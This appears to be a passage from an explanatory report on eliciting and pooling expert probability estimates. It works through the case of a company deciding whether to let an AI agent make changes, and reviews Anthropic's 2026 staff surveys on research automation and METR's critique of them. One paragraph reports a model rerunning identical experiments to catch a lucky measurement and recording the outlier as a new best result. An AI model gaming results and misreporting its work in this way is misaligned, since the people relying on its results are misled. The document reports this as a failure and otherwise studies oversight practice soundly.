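The simplest format is a single probability, like the six in the company's example. It is quick, and the company can compare it directly with the limit. But it doesn't show how the expert chose the number. One expert may say 5% after reading the agent's last 300 changes, and another may say 5% because it sounds cautious.

For a quantity, such as how many of the agent's 400 changes engineers will have to reverse, analysts often ask each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 3, 10 and 30 sees a 5% chance that the number will be below 3, a 50% chance that it will be below 10, and a 5% chance that it will be above 30. The expert therefore sees a 90% chance that the number will be between 3 and 30.

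Experts' ranges usually contain the true value less often than the experts expect. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) notes that distributions built from such ranges tend to be too narrow. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* explains that people put the outer points too close to the middle and so underestimate the probability of extreme results. This matters for the company, because a serious incident is an extreme result. One remedy is to ask for a less demanding range. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked health experts for their most likely value and an 80% range, because ranges at that level typically show less overconfidence.

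The third format comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi method that seeks shared understanding, not consensus, and combines the final answers mathematically. Its four-step question asks for:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best guess;
4. the expert's confidence, as a percentage, that the range from lowest to highest contains the truth.

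Experts choose their own confidence level instead of having it fixed by the percentile format. They give the extremes first so that they consider evidence in both directions before becoming attached to a best guess.

The four-step question suits quantities better than one-off probabilities. The company will eventually count how many changes its engineers reversed, and can then check whether each range contained that number. It can't check a range around the probability of an incident in that way. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, point out that the usual format for probabilities asks only for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, and does not tie the bounds to percentiles. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a study that used this shorter format to ask how likely social science findings were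 to replicate. SaferAI's December 2025 study used all four steps for probabilities as well, in which case the fourth number records only how firmly the expert holds the estimate.

### How much the four-step question helps

The main evidence for the format is *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In three small studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology used the format to predict disease rates or the size of marine animal populations. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but substantially less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question produced less overconfidence than asking for a best guess and a range at a fixed confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to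 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

Asking for the extremes first doesn't seem to help much. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, had 550 members of the public estimate percentages, and varied whether they gave their best guess before or after the range. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the truth. Giving the range first made the best guesses slightly more accurate at most. The experiments did not test the format's other feature, letting people choose their own confidence level, so that could still be useful.

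Calibration was similar across very different groups. The 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time for Speirs-Bridge's specialists, 62–67% of the time in Mandel's three experiments, and 69% of the time for the typical participant in the Great Barrier Reef study before any discussion. Until the company has better evidence about its own experts, it should assume that a range labelled 80% will contain the truth only about two-thirds of the time. But individuals vary a great deal. In the reef study, the typical woman's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, though the women's ranges were somewhat wider.

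### Rescaling ranges to the same confidence level

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that the company can't compare directly. A range of 5 to 20 held with 60% confidence may express more doubt than a wider one held with 90%. The usual solution is to stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, then

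new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

The table applies this to four invented answers about how many of the agent's 400 changes engineers will have to reverse.

| Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 60% | 4 to 24 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 80% | 6 to 16 |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 100% | 2 to 34 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 50% | 0 to 21 |

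The formula can produce impossible values. For the last answer, it gives a lower bound of −1.4, and the analyst cuts the range off at zero because engineers can't reverse a negative number of changes. The same thing happens with small probabilities, but there a lower bound of zero would mean that an incident might be impossible, which the expert never said. In the December study, Murray and colleagues avoided this by fitting each expert's probability estimates to a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1.

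Either approach adds something the expert did not supply. As Hemming and colleagues note, the format doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, or how much of the remaining doubt lies on each side of the range. They rescaled mainly so that participants could compare their answers, and encouraged anyone whose new range looked wrong to change it. The company should do the same, and keep the original four numbers.

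### Fifty estimates for each expert

Asking for steps, ranges and reasons creates a lot of work for experts. For the December study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the study's nine risk models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small business. The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the probability of success at each step and the damage, and each had to be estimated at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had up to 50 estimates to make, each with four numbers and a written reason, and then had to go through them again in a second round.

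Murray and colleagues report that the process took weeks or months. They asked fewer questions by skipping any probability whose baseline was already 85% or higher, since AI could not raise it much further. To limit fatigue, they let the experts work in their own time.

Some of the answers still looked odd. One expert gave the same estimate for all five capability levels of a factor. Another, asked how much AI would help the attackers, gave a figure a third of the baseline and seems to have ignored the baseline. Tiredness could plausibly explain both answers, but the first expert may have believed that a better model would make no difference to that factor.

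The experts also differed in how they used their ranges. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. At the low end, the width of an expert's range is a very poor guide to how much to doubt that expert. Disagreement was greatest over quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps partly because these estimates have no upper limit, while probabilities stop at 100%.

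SaferAI also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such a system could help the company draft the steps and find gaps in them, but it would be a poor substitute for the people who know what an outage costs.

The company's own form can be much shorter, with six questions covering the four steps, the overall probability and the number of reversed changes. An expert can answer them carefully in one sitting.

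### Anchors and private answers

People often start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes anchoring as one possible reason for experts' overconfidence. The 25% baseline in SaferAI's pilot was an obvious anchor. For the easiest task, all seven experts whose answers appear in the published data gave final estimates between 25.5% and 30%. For the next task, one of them first wrote 25.1%, which makes sense only as a small addition to 25%.

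These answers may have been reasonable, because a model that can solve only easy exercises probably adds little to what criminals can already do. The pilot can't distinguish between the two explanations, since everyone saw the same baseline. In a small check for the method paper, Murray and colleagues gave an expert reviewer twelve baseline probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and people can reject a number and still be influenced by it.

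The order of questions can have a similar effect. The pilot's tasks went from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. Giving each expert the questions in a different order would at least keep the order from biasing everyone's estimates in the same direction.

The company's experts need the agent's test results and the record of past incidents, preferably as counts ("two serious incidents in 1,600 approved changes"). To avoid anchoring, the company should withhold only other people's judgments, such as the vendor's estimate of a 0.5% probability of an incident or the head of engineering's opinion, until the experts have written down their own answers.

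Experts should write their answers privately, before any discussion. In the pilot, they had seven and a half minutes per task to read the material and enter an estimate with a short reason. They then saw their group's estimates, talked for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise. One expert first gave 75% for the easiest task and changed it to 30% after seeing the others' answers. The expert may have corrected a misreading or given in to the majority, but left no written reason that would show which. Without the private answer, nobody would have known that the estimate had changed.

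For the task that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, one group's estimates ran from 35% to 55% before discussion, and the other's from 25.1% to 30%. Afterwards they ran from 35% to 45% and from 27% to 28%. Estimates within each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the groups remained. An organizer who had convened only the second group and kept only its final answers would have reported near-perfect agreement.

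Written answers also expose simple mistakes. A participant in the reef study predicted a starfish density of 60 per survey tow, then noticed the error during the discussion and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Someone should therefore check every extreme answer with the expert who gave it, because the expert who said 30% may have meant 3%.

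## A case: Anthropic's staff surveys on replacing a researcher

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to answer a question much like the company's. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, require it to judge whether each major new model could automate AI research, because such a model might speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. In February and April 2026, part of its evidence came from surveys of its own staff. Anthropic published many of the details and an outside organization reviewed the February survey, so readers can see how the answer options, the wording and the follow-up conversations affected the result.

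### Why test scores stopped being enough

Anthropic had relied on rule-out tests, which use tasks any AI researcher could do. A model that fails them can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may still be unable to, because the job involves more than those tasks.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one set of internal research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It scored 0.613 on another set, where Anthropic had treated any score below 0.6 as showing that a model was not yet equal to an entry-level researcher. The designer of those tasks had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgment, so the process depended on expert opinion even before anyone ran a survey.

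Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the document that accompanied its release, explains that the decision therefore rested mainly on the survey and on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. But Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for any model more capable than the previous one, as if the model had crossed the threshold, so that its safeguards would not depend on such a subjective judgment. The payment company could similarly keep its automatic reversal in place even if all six experts thought an incident unlikely.

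The tests were even less useful for assessing the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One task was to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equated a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of a person's work, and the model achieved a 399-fold improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concludes that these tasks no longer provide evidence that a model falls short. Anthropic had said in February that it might build longer tasks, but a task that takes a researcher two weeks is slow to write and hard to grade.

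### Sixteen people and Claude Opus 4.6

In 2025 Anthropic asked seven of its researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought so. For a later model, Opus 4.6, it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and connects it to those tools). It included people from infrastructure and maintenance as well as research, to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. Some of their experience was with an earlier version of the model.

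Five of the 16 did not at first choose the answer that implied the lowest risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

The staff also said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to decide what mattered most. These comments are arguably more useful than the count, because someone can test them. But according to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. So part of the disagreement was about how good the tools would be in three months, which the question didn't specify.

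### METR's review

In May 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which rates each problem by severity. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to affect that conclusion. The table lists the objections to the survey, including one that METR dropped from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

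| Objection | METR's rating | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "under 50%" | Significant | Add an option such as "under 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work, especially with a model they have hardly used | Significant | Describe what access each person had and for how long; also report other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency |
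| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Report fifteen answers and one person who did not directly answer |
| The title and wording leaned towards ruling the capability out | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Minor | None |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Ask more people |

The most serious flaw is the lowest option, "under 50%". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand and someone who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box. On this form, the company's six experts would all have given the same answer. Even sixteen sincere answers of "under 50%" would show only that everybody thought success less likely than failure, but Anthropic was using them to support a risk rating of "very low". Of METR's two repairs, accepting any percentage would suit the company better than adding an "under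 1%" box, which would separate only the expert who said 0.5% from the other five.

The objection to the wording concerns three features of the form. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name at the time for a stricter level of safeguards. The opening told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but suspected that the title and opening might make staff somewhat readier to give answers that ruled the level out. It also suspected that the table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do. Both effects are plausible, particularly since answers that didn't rule the level out could have meant more work for colleagues, but nobody tested a neutral version of the form.

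The missing answer belonged to one of the five people Anthropic contacted. This person never directly said that the chance was under 50%, and Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may have been right, but someone who misunderstood the question hasn't answered it, and METR objected to Anthropic's counting this as a negative answer.

METR also had two objections to the argument based on the survey. First, the survey concerned full replacement of a researcher, but AI could speed up research dramatically without that, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI would automate AI research before those fields. Both objections concern the choice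 of event, so even perfectly accurate probabilities would not have resolved them.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its agreement therefore does not show that the survey was sound.

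Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it removed nothing. In future, METR aims to limit such rights to removing sensitive information.

### Following up on one side only

METR rated the selective follow-up as minor partly because it had seen summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. That rating seems too lenient, because the follow-up changed the headline result from five worried people out of 16 to none, probably a bigger effect than any other feature of the survey had.

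This kind of follow-up can bias a result even if nobody is pressured. People misread questions in both directions, so some who ticked the high-risk box and some who ticked the low-risk box would change their answers after a conversation. If the organizers talk only to those who ticked the high-risk box, they correct only the mistakes that made the risk look larger.

The effect could decide the payment company's case. Suppose the company questions only the expert who said 30%. That expert realizes the estimate included outages shorter than four hours and lowers it to 10%. The average of the six estimates falls from 8.1% to 4.75%, and the company gives the agent permission. But suppose the expert who said 0.5% had also made a mistake and would have raised the estimate to 4% if asked. With both corrections, the average would have been 5.3%, and the company would have refused.

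The 30% estimate may still deserve the longest discussion. But the company should ask all six experts the same clarifying questions, preferably through someone who doesn't need the agent to be approved, and keep both the original and revised answers. With sixty experts, it could question everyone who gave a high estimate and a random sample of the rest.

### Eighteen people and Claude Mythos Preview

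In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time. It published the numbers and said they would probably fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had in February.

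Before the follow-up, the February count was five of 16 (31%), close to April's five of 18 (28%). The published results, none of 16 and then five of 18, suggest a sharp rise in worry almost entirely because the April figure did not include a follow-up. The comparison is rough, because the two groups may not have contained the same people or seen identical options. Still, opinion moved surprisingly little given that Mythos Preview was a far stronger model than Opus 4.6, perhaps because the answers depend more on how people read the question than on what the model can do.

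Publishing the raw answers was an improvement, but Anthropic still discounted them by assuming the outcome of conversations it did not hold. The February conversations weakly support that assumption because they involved only people whose answers could be revised downward.

### When a majority hides a minority

Anthropic judged that the April answers were consistent with a model that could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, and most of the 18 did seem to think it couldn't. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had used an explicit majority rule. The model would stay below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

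The objection to such a rule is that a minority view can be evidence of substantial risk. If a quarter of the people who work with a model every day believe it could do a junior colleague's job, the model would still pass, though it would be strange to treat the possibility as ruled out. In the April survey, even if the 13 people whose probabilities Anthropic did not report all thought the chance was zero, the average would be about 17%, counting the person who said "already" as 100%. A majority of the payment company's experts would also approve the agent, although their average is above the limit.

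The minority might also know something the others don't, because how much a model can do depends on how people run it. On the code-speeding task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental one. An employee who has built an unusually good setup may have seen abilities that the other 17 have not. But the one person who said "already" may instead have had a narrow idea of what a junior researcher does. The sensible response is to test which explanation is right, for instance by giving the model a week of an entry-level researcher's real assignments and letting that employee choose the setup.

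Because the survey question has a three-month horizon, Anthropic could also check each person's prediction against whether anyone managed to build the replacement in that time. A few rounds would begin to show whose predictions are more reliable, though the result would be unclear if staff never tried to build a replacement.

### How Anthropic reached its decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for applying the policy, made the decision after talking to employees and watching how research was going; the survey was not decisive. The officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily inspect the basis for this judgment, and that the company was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

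Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to give some idea of the basis for its conclusion. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking for a fact-check. In another, the model reran identical code in most of about 160 experiments, looking for a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. These examples show that the model lacked the judgment of a good researcher. But Anthropic chose them because they illustrated its conclusion, so they can't show how often such failures occurred.

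By this time the threshold had also changed. A model would now meet it if it could either replace the entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing one junior researcher is easier than replacing everyone, so a "no" to the survey question would still imply a "no" to the first condition. It would be weak evidence about the second, because a model could speed up a laboratory without filling anyone's job.

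For the second part, Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index of capability, and compared its models' recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts divided the period. That looks like the doubling that the policy warned about. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused it, for four reasons:

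- The people behind the identifiable advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help.
- The trend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up later work.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large.
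- When it investigated early claims that the model had made a major research contribution alone, the contributions turned out to be smaller than people had thought, or different in kind.

Most of this list is based on staff opinion, in the form of interviews, self-estimates and reports of what the model had done. The last item is also another one-sided follow-up, as Anthropic notes, because the company investigated claims that AI had done a great deal but did not look equally hard for contributions that nobody had noticed.

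### What developers believe about their own speed

METR most distrusts answers like the estimate of a fourfold gain, because of its own experiments. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

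That result is now out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. The original finding about beliefs is less dated. People who had just finished the work could not tell whether a tool had sped them up or slowed them down.

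METR's objection is that self-estimates are a poor measure in either direction, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated the danger. The developers in the trial overrated AI's help, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, the true gain was less than fourfold and the case against a doubling is stronger. Staff estimates for Opus 4.6 had ranged from 30% to 700% extra productivity, with a median of 100%, though some of that spread must reflect different jobs. METR still collects such opinions itself, and between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work.

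The payment company faces the same problem when it asks its engineers how much time the agent saves or how often they catch its mistakes. It should measure both from its records and ask experts only about what the records can't cover.

### From June to August 2026

After April, Anthropic still considered staff opinion but no longer based its conclusions mainly on a count of survey answers. Its next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview, so the earlier conclusion covered them. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was more capable and needed a new judgment. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) bases that judgment on the findings that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers after extensive internal use, and that there was no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that AI could explain. The results of METR's tests were consistent with this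 judgment. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 also has sections on the capability trend and on internal measures.

The August 2026 risk report covered a stronger model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic does not intend to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also noted signs that models' ability to do research was accelerating, but Anthropic still judged the speed-up from AI to be less than twofold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as still "low" but held with noticeably less conviction, although the overall rating in February had been "very low".

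*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) describes CoBench, a new test that measures the share of problems already solved by Anthropic's staff for which a model can find the root cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score 85%.

CoBench is a better basis than 16 tick-box answers for judging whether a model can replace a researcher, because its problems come from the job and have known answers. But Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it. The 85% threshold is a judgment call, as was the 0.6 threshold that Opus 4.6 passed in February. Diagnosing problems is only part of a researcher's work, so a model could pass 85% and still choose its projects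 badly.

Anthropic also continued to ask its engineers, and according to thezvi, substantial numbers of them now thought that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. The August report relied on even fewer people for other fields. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from an interview with one person.

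## Combining the numbers with equal weights

Once the six experts have written down their answers and corrected any misreadings, the company needs a single probability to compare with its 5% limit. The simplest rules give every expert equal weight. Three are in common use, and they don't all lead to the same decision on the company's numbers.

### Three rules and two decisions

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

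linear pool = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With an even number of experts, it is usually the midpoint of the two middle answers, which here are 2% and 5%.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, starts by turning each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

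pooled odds *o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

logarithmic pool = *o* / (1 + *o*)

The company's six odds are 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 0.4286. The sixth root of their product is 0.0371, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected cost of an incident | Decision at the 5% limit |
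|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.1% | $162,000 | Refuse |
| Median | 3.5% | $70,000 | Grant |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.6% | $71,000 | Grant |

The highest answer dominates the linear pool. The expert who said 30% contributes 5 of the 8.1 percentage points, so the average would have reached the limit even if the other five had all said zero. The logarithmic pool compares answers by the ratio of their odds, and by that measure 0.5% is further from 5% than 30% is. When every answer is below 50%, the linear pool is never lower than the logarithmic pool, so the linear pool is the stricter rule for rare harms.

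The difference between linear and logarithmic pools is easy to miss in ordinary tests of forecasting rules. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for any two forecasts both pools fall on the same side of 50%. A test that scores yes-or-no predictions at that threshold will therefore find them equally good, even though they can disagree at a threshold of 5%.

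The company must therefore choose its rule for combining the answers before it sees them. Otherwise, a manager who wants the agent approved can reasonably argue for the median because it resists outliers, and one who doesn't can just as reasonably argue for the average because it takes every warning into account.

### When the linear pool is the right rule

The linear pool gives exactly the right probability when the answers describe alternative possibilities and only one of them is real. Tammet and colleagues use the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

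The company is in a similar position if it believes one of its six experts understands the payment system correctly but has no idea which. There is then a one-in-six chance that the probability of an incident is 30%, and the expected cost of $162,000 is well above the $100,000 benefit.

The linear pool also gives the same total probability when the company divides an event into kinds. Suppose that two experts each give a 10% probability of a serious incident. One attributes 9 percentage points to faulty code and 1 to deleted storage, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% for each cause and 10% in total. The logarithmic pool, applied to the three outcomes (faulty code, deleted storage, no incident), gives a total of 6.3%, although both experts said 10%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that nobody can manipulate the linear pool's probability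 for an event by adding other events to the list, because it depends only on what the experts said about that event.

### When the logarithmic pool is the right rule

Dietrich and List nevertheless think the linear pool is better justified as a fair compromise than as a way of tracking the evidence. Their main argument for the logarithmic pool is that, unlike the linear pool, it gives the same result whether the experts take new evidence into account before pooling or the analyst does so afterwards.

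For example, suppose the agent passes a rehearsal. The chance of passing was 40% if a serious incident is coming and 70% if not, so a pass multiplies the odds of an incident by 4/7. If each expert updates and the company then averages the new answers, the linear pool is 5.1%. If the company instead updates the old average of 8.1%, the linear pool is 4.8%. The order therefore determines whether the agent gets its permission. The logarithmic pool is 2.1% in either order.

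This is a real advantage, but the linear pool's defenders reply that if one expert is assumed to be right, the pass is also evidence about which one, and it slightly favours those who gave low probabilities. Averaging the updated answers with equal weights ignores this evidence, so 4.8% is the correct figure. A company that uses the linear pool should therefore apply late evidence to the average or run a new round of questions.

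The logarithmic pool fits best when all the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, as they might after a long discussion. Dietrich and List argue that neither pool is right if the experts have different information. When several people reach the same probability from separate evidence, the group has more evidence than any of its members, so its probability should usually be more extreme than theirs.

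### When the median is the right rule

The median is useful when some answers may be mistakes or attempts to influence the decision. If the expert who said 30% had said 90%, the median would still have been 3.5%, but the linear pool would have risen to 18.1% and the logarithmic pool to 5.8%, enough to reverse the decision under the logarithmic pool. With the median, an engineer who doesn't want to be on call for 90 nights therefore gains nothing by exaggerating an answer that is already above the median.

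But the median limits the influence of an outlier whether it is right or wrong. The expert who said 30% may be the only one who knows that the agent can read a file containing an access token for the backups, yet the median would be the same if that expert had said 6%.

The median is also sensitive to answers near the middle. If the expert who said 2% had said 6%, the median would have been 5.5% and the company would have refused permission. With an odd number of experts, the median is below the limit exactly when most of the experts' answers are, so using it amounts to a majority vote and can hide a worried minority, as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4.5 could.

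### An answer of zero

If the expert who said 0.5% had said zero, the linear pool would have fallen only from 8.1% to 8.0%, and the median would not have changed. The logarithmic pool would have been zero, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities together. If another expert had also said 100%, the logarithmic pool would have been undefined.

Answers close to zero have a milder version of the same effect. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which have a logarithmic pool of about 3% and an average of 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this in the method's favour because the logarithmic pool, unlike the linear pool, takes low probabilities seriously. That is reasonable if the person who says 0.1% has good grounds for it. But few people can reliably tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million,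 and a company will rarely have enough outcomes to check.

Analysts usually replace zeros with a small positive number, but the choice of number affects the result. If the company replaces the zero with 0.1%, the logarithmic pool is 2.8%, compared with 0.9% if it uses one in a million. The company would do better to ask the expert whether an incident really is impossible, and to set a minimum probability in advance in case the expert insists that it is.

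### Extremizing

If six forecasters each say 60% and each has different evidence, someone who had all their evidence could justifiably be more confident than any of them. Extremizing pushes the pooled probability away from 50% to account for this, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. *Aggregating forecasts* describes research that estimated this power from forecasting data to be between 1.161 and 3.921.

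That range is far too wide for the company. The lower figure would reduce its logarithmic pool from 3.6% to 2.1%, and the higher figure would reduce it to about 1 in 400,000. A power of only 1.22 would bring even the linear pool below the limit.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains when extremizing is justified. Each expert's answer combines private evidence with the base rate, which is how often such events happen. All the experts know the base rate, so it should count only once, but because it influences every answer, the average is still pulled towards it.

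One of their examples concerns loan defaults. Two analysts initially think a borrower is as likely to default as not. Each sees records of two past loans that both ended in default and raises the probability of default for the next borrower to 75%. If they saw four different loans, the correct combined probability is 83%. If one loan was in both samples, it is 80%, and if they saw the same two loans, it stays at 75%. Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Suppose the shared loan ended in default but the second analyst's other loan did not, so this analyst's estimate is 50%. The average is then 62.5%, but the three loans together justify only 60%.

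Extremizing assumes that the experts hold at least partly separate information. If most of the company's experts relied on the vendor's test report, their agreement is little reason for extra confidence.

For rare harms, 50% is also the wrong starting point. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%, because it is further from this base rate. Extremizing should push the pooled probability away from the base rate, which *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) treats as the pivot that determines the direction of the push.

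The new log-odds are *b* + *k*(*m* − *b*), where *b* is the log-odds of the base rate, *m* is the average of the experts' log-odds and *k* is the strength of the push. The table applies a push of *k* = 1.5 to the company's logarithmic pool of 3.6%.

| Push away from | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| A base rate of 10% | 2.1% |
| A base rate of 1% | 6.6% |

If serious incidents normally occur in 1% of such deployments, the experts' answers on the whole point to a higher risk than that, and combining separate warnings should raise the probability. The standard method would instead lower it to 0.7%, and the company would grant a permission it should refuse.

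Extremizing has support for other kinds of question. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, when experts have different information, a small push is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to worsen it, though it measures the push from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues' method, which includes the base rate, was more accurate than existing methods at predicting loan defaults and defective used cars. But they fitted it to about a million loans and 73,000 cars, and they combined forecasts from three statistical models. The company has six people and no record of their past forecasts, so it should not extremize.

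### Combining whole distributions

The company also asked how many of the agent's 400 changes its engineers will have to reverse. Each expert answers with a range, which the analyst turns into a distribution. The analyst can then average the distributions in two ways.

Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the number will be between 5 and 15, and another is 90% sure that it will be between 35 and 45. Averaging their quantiles means averaging the two low ends and the two high ends, which gives a range of 20 to 30. This range is as narrow as each expert's own and contains only numbers that both experts thought very unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead gives half the probability to numbers around 10 and half to numbers around 40. If each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the new 90% range runs from about 6 to 44.

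Both methods give a mean of 25, but averaging quantiles puts the centre between the experts and keeps the width the same, while averaging distributions adds the distance between the experts to the uncertainty. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that the variance from averaging quantiles is never larger than the variance from averaging distributions. The logarithmic pool also gives 20 to 30 in this example, so it does not widen the range. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* warns that this pool can put most of the probability in the gap between experts who disagree.

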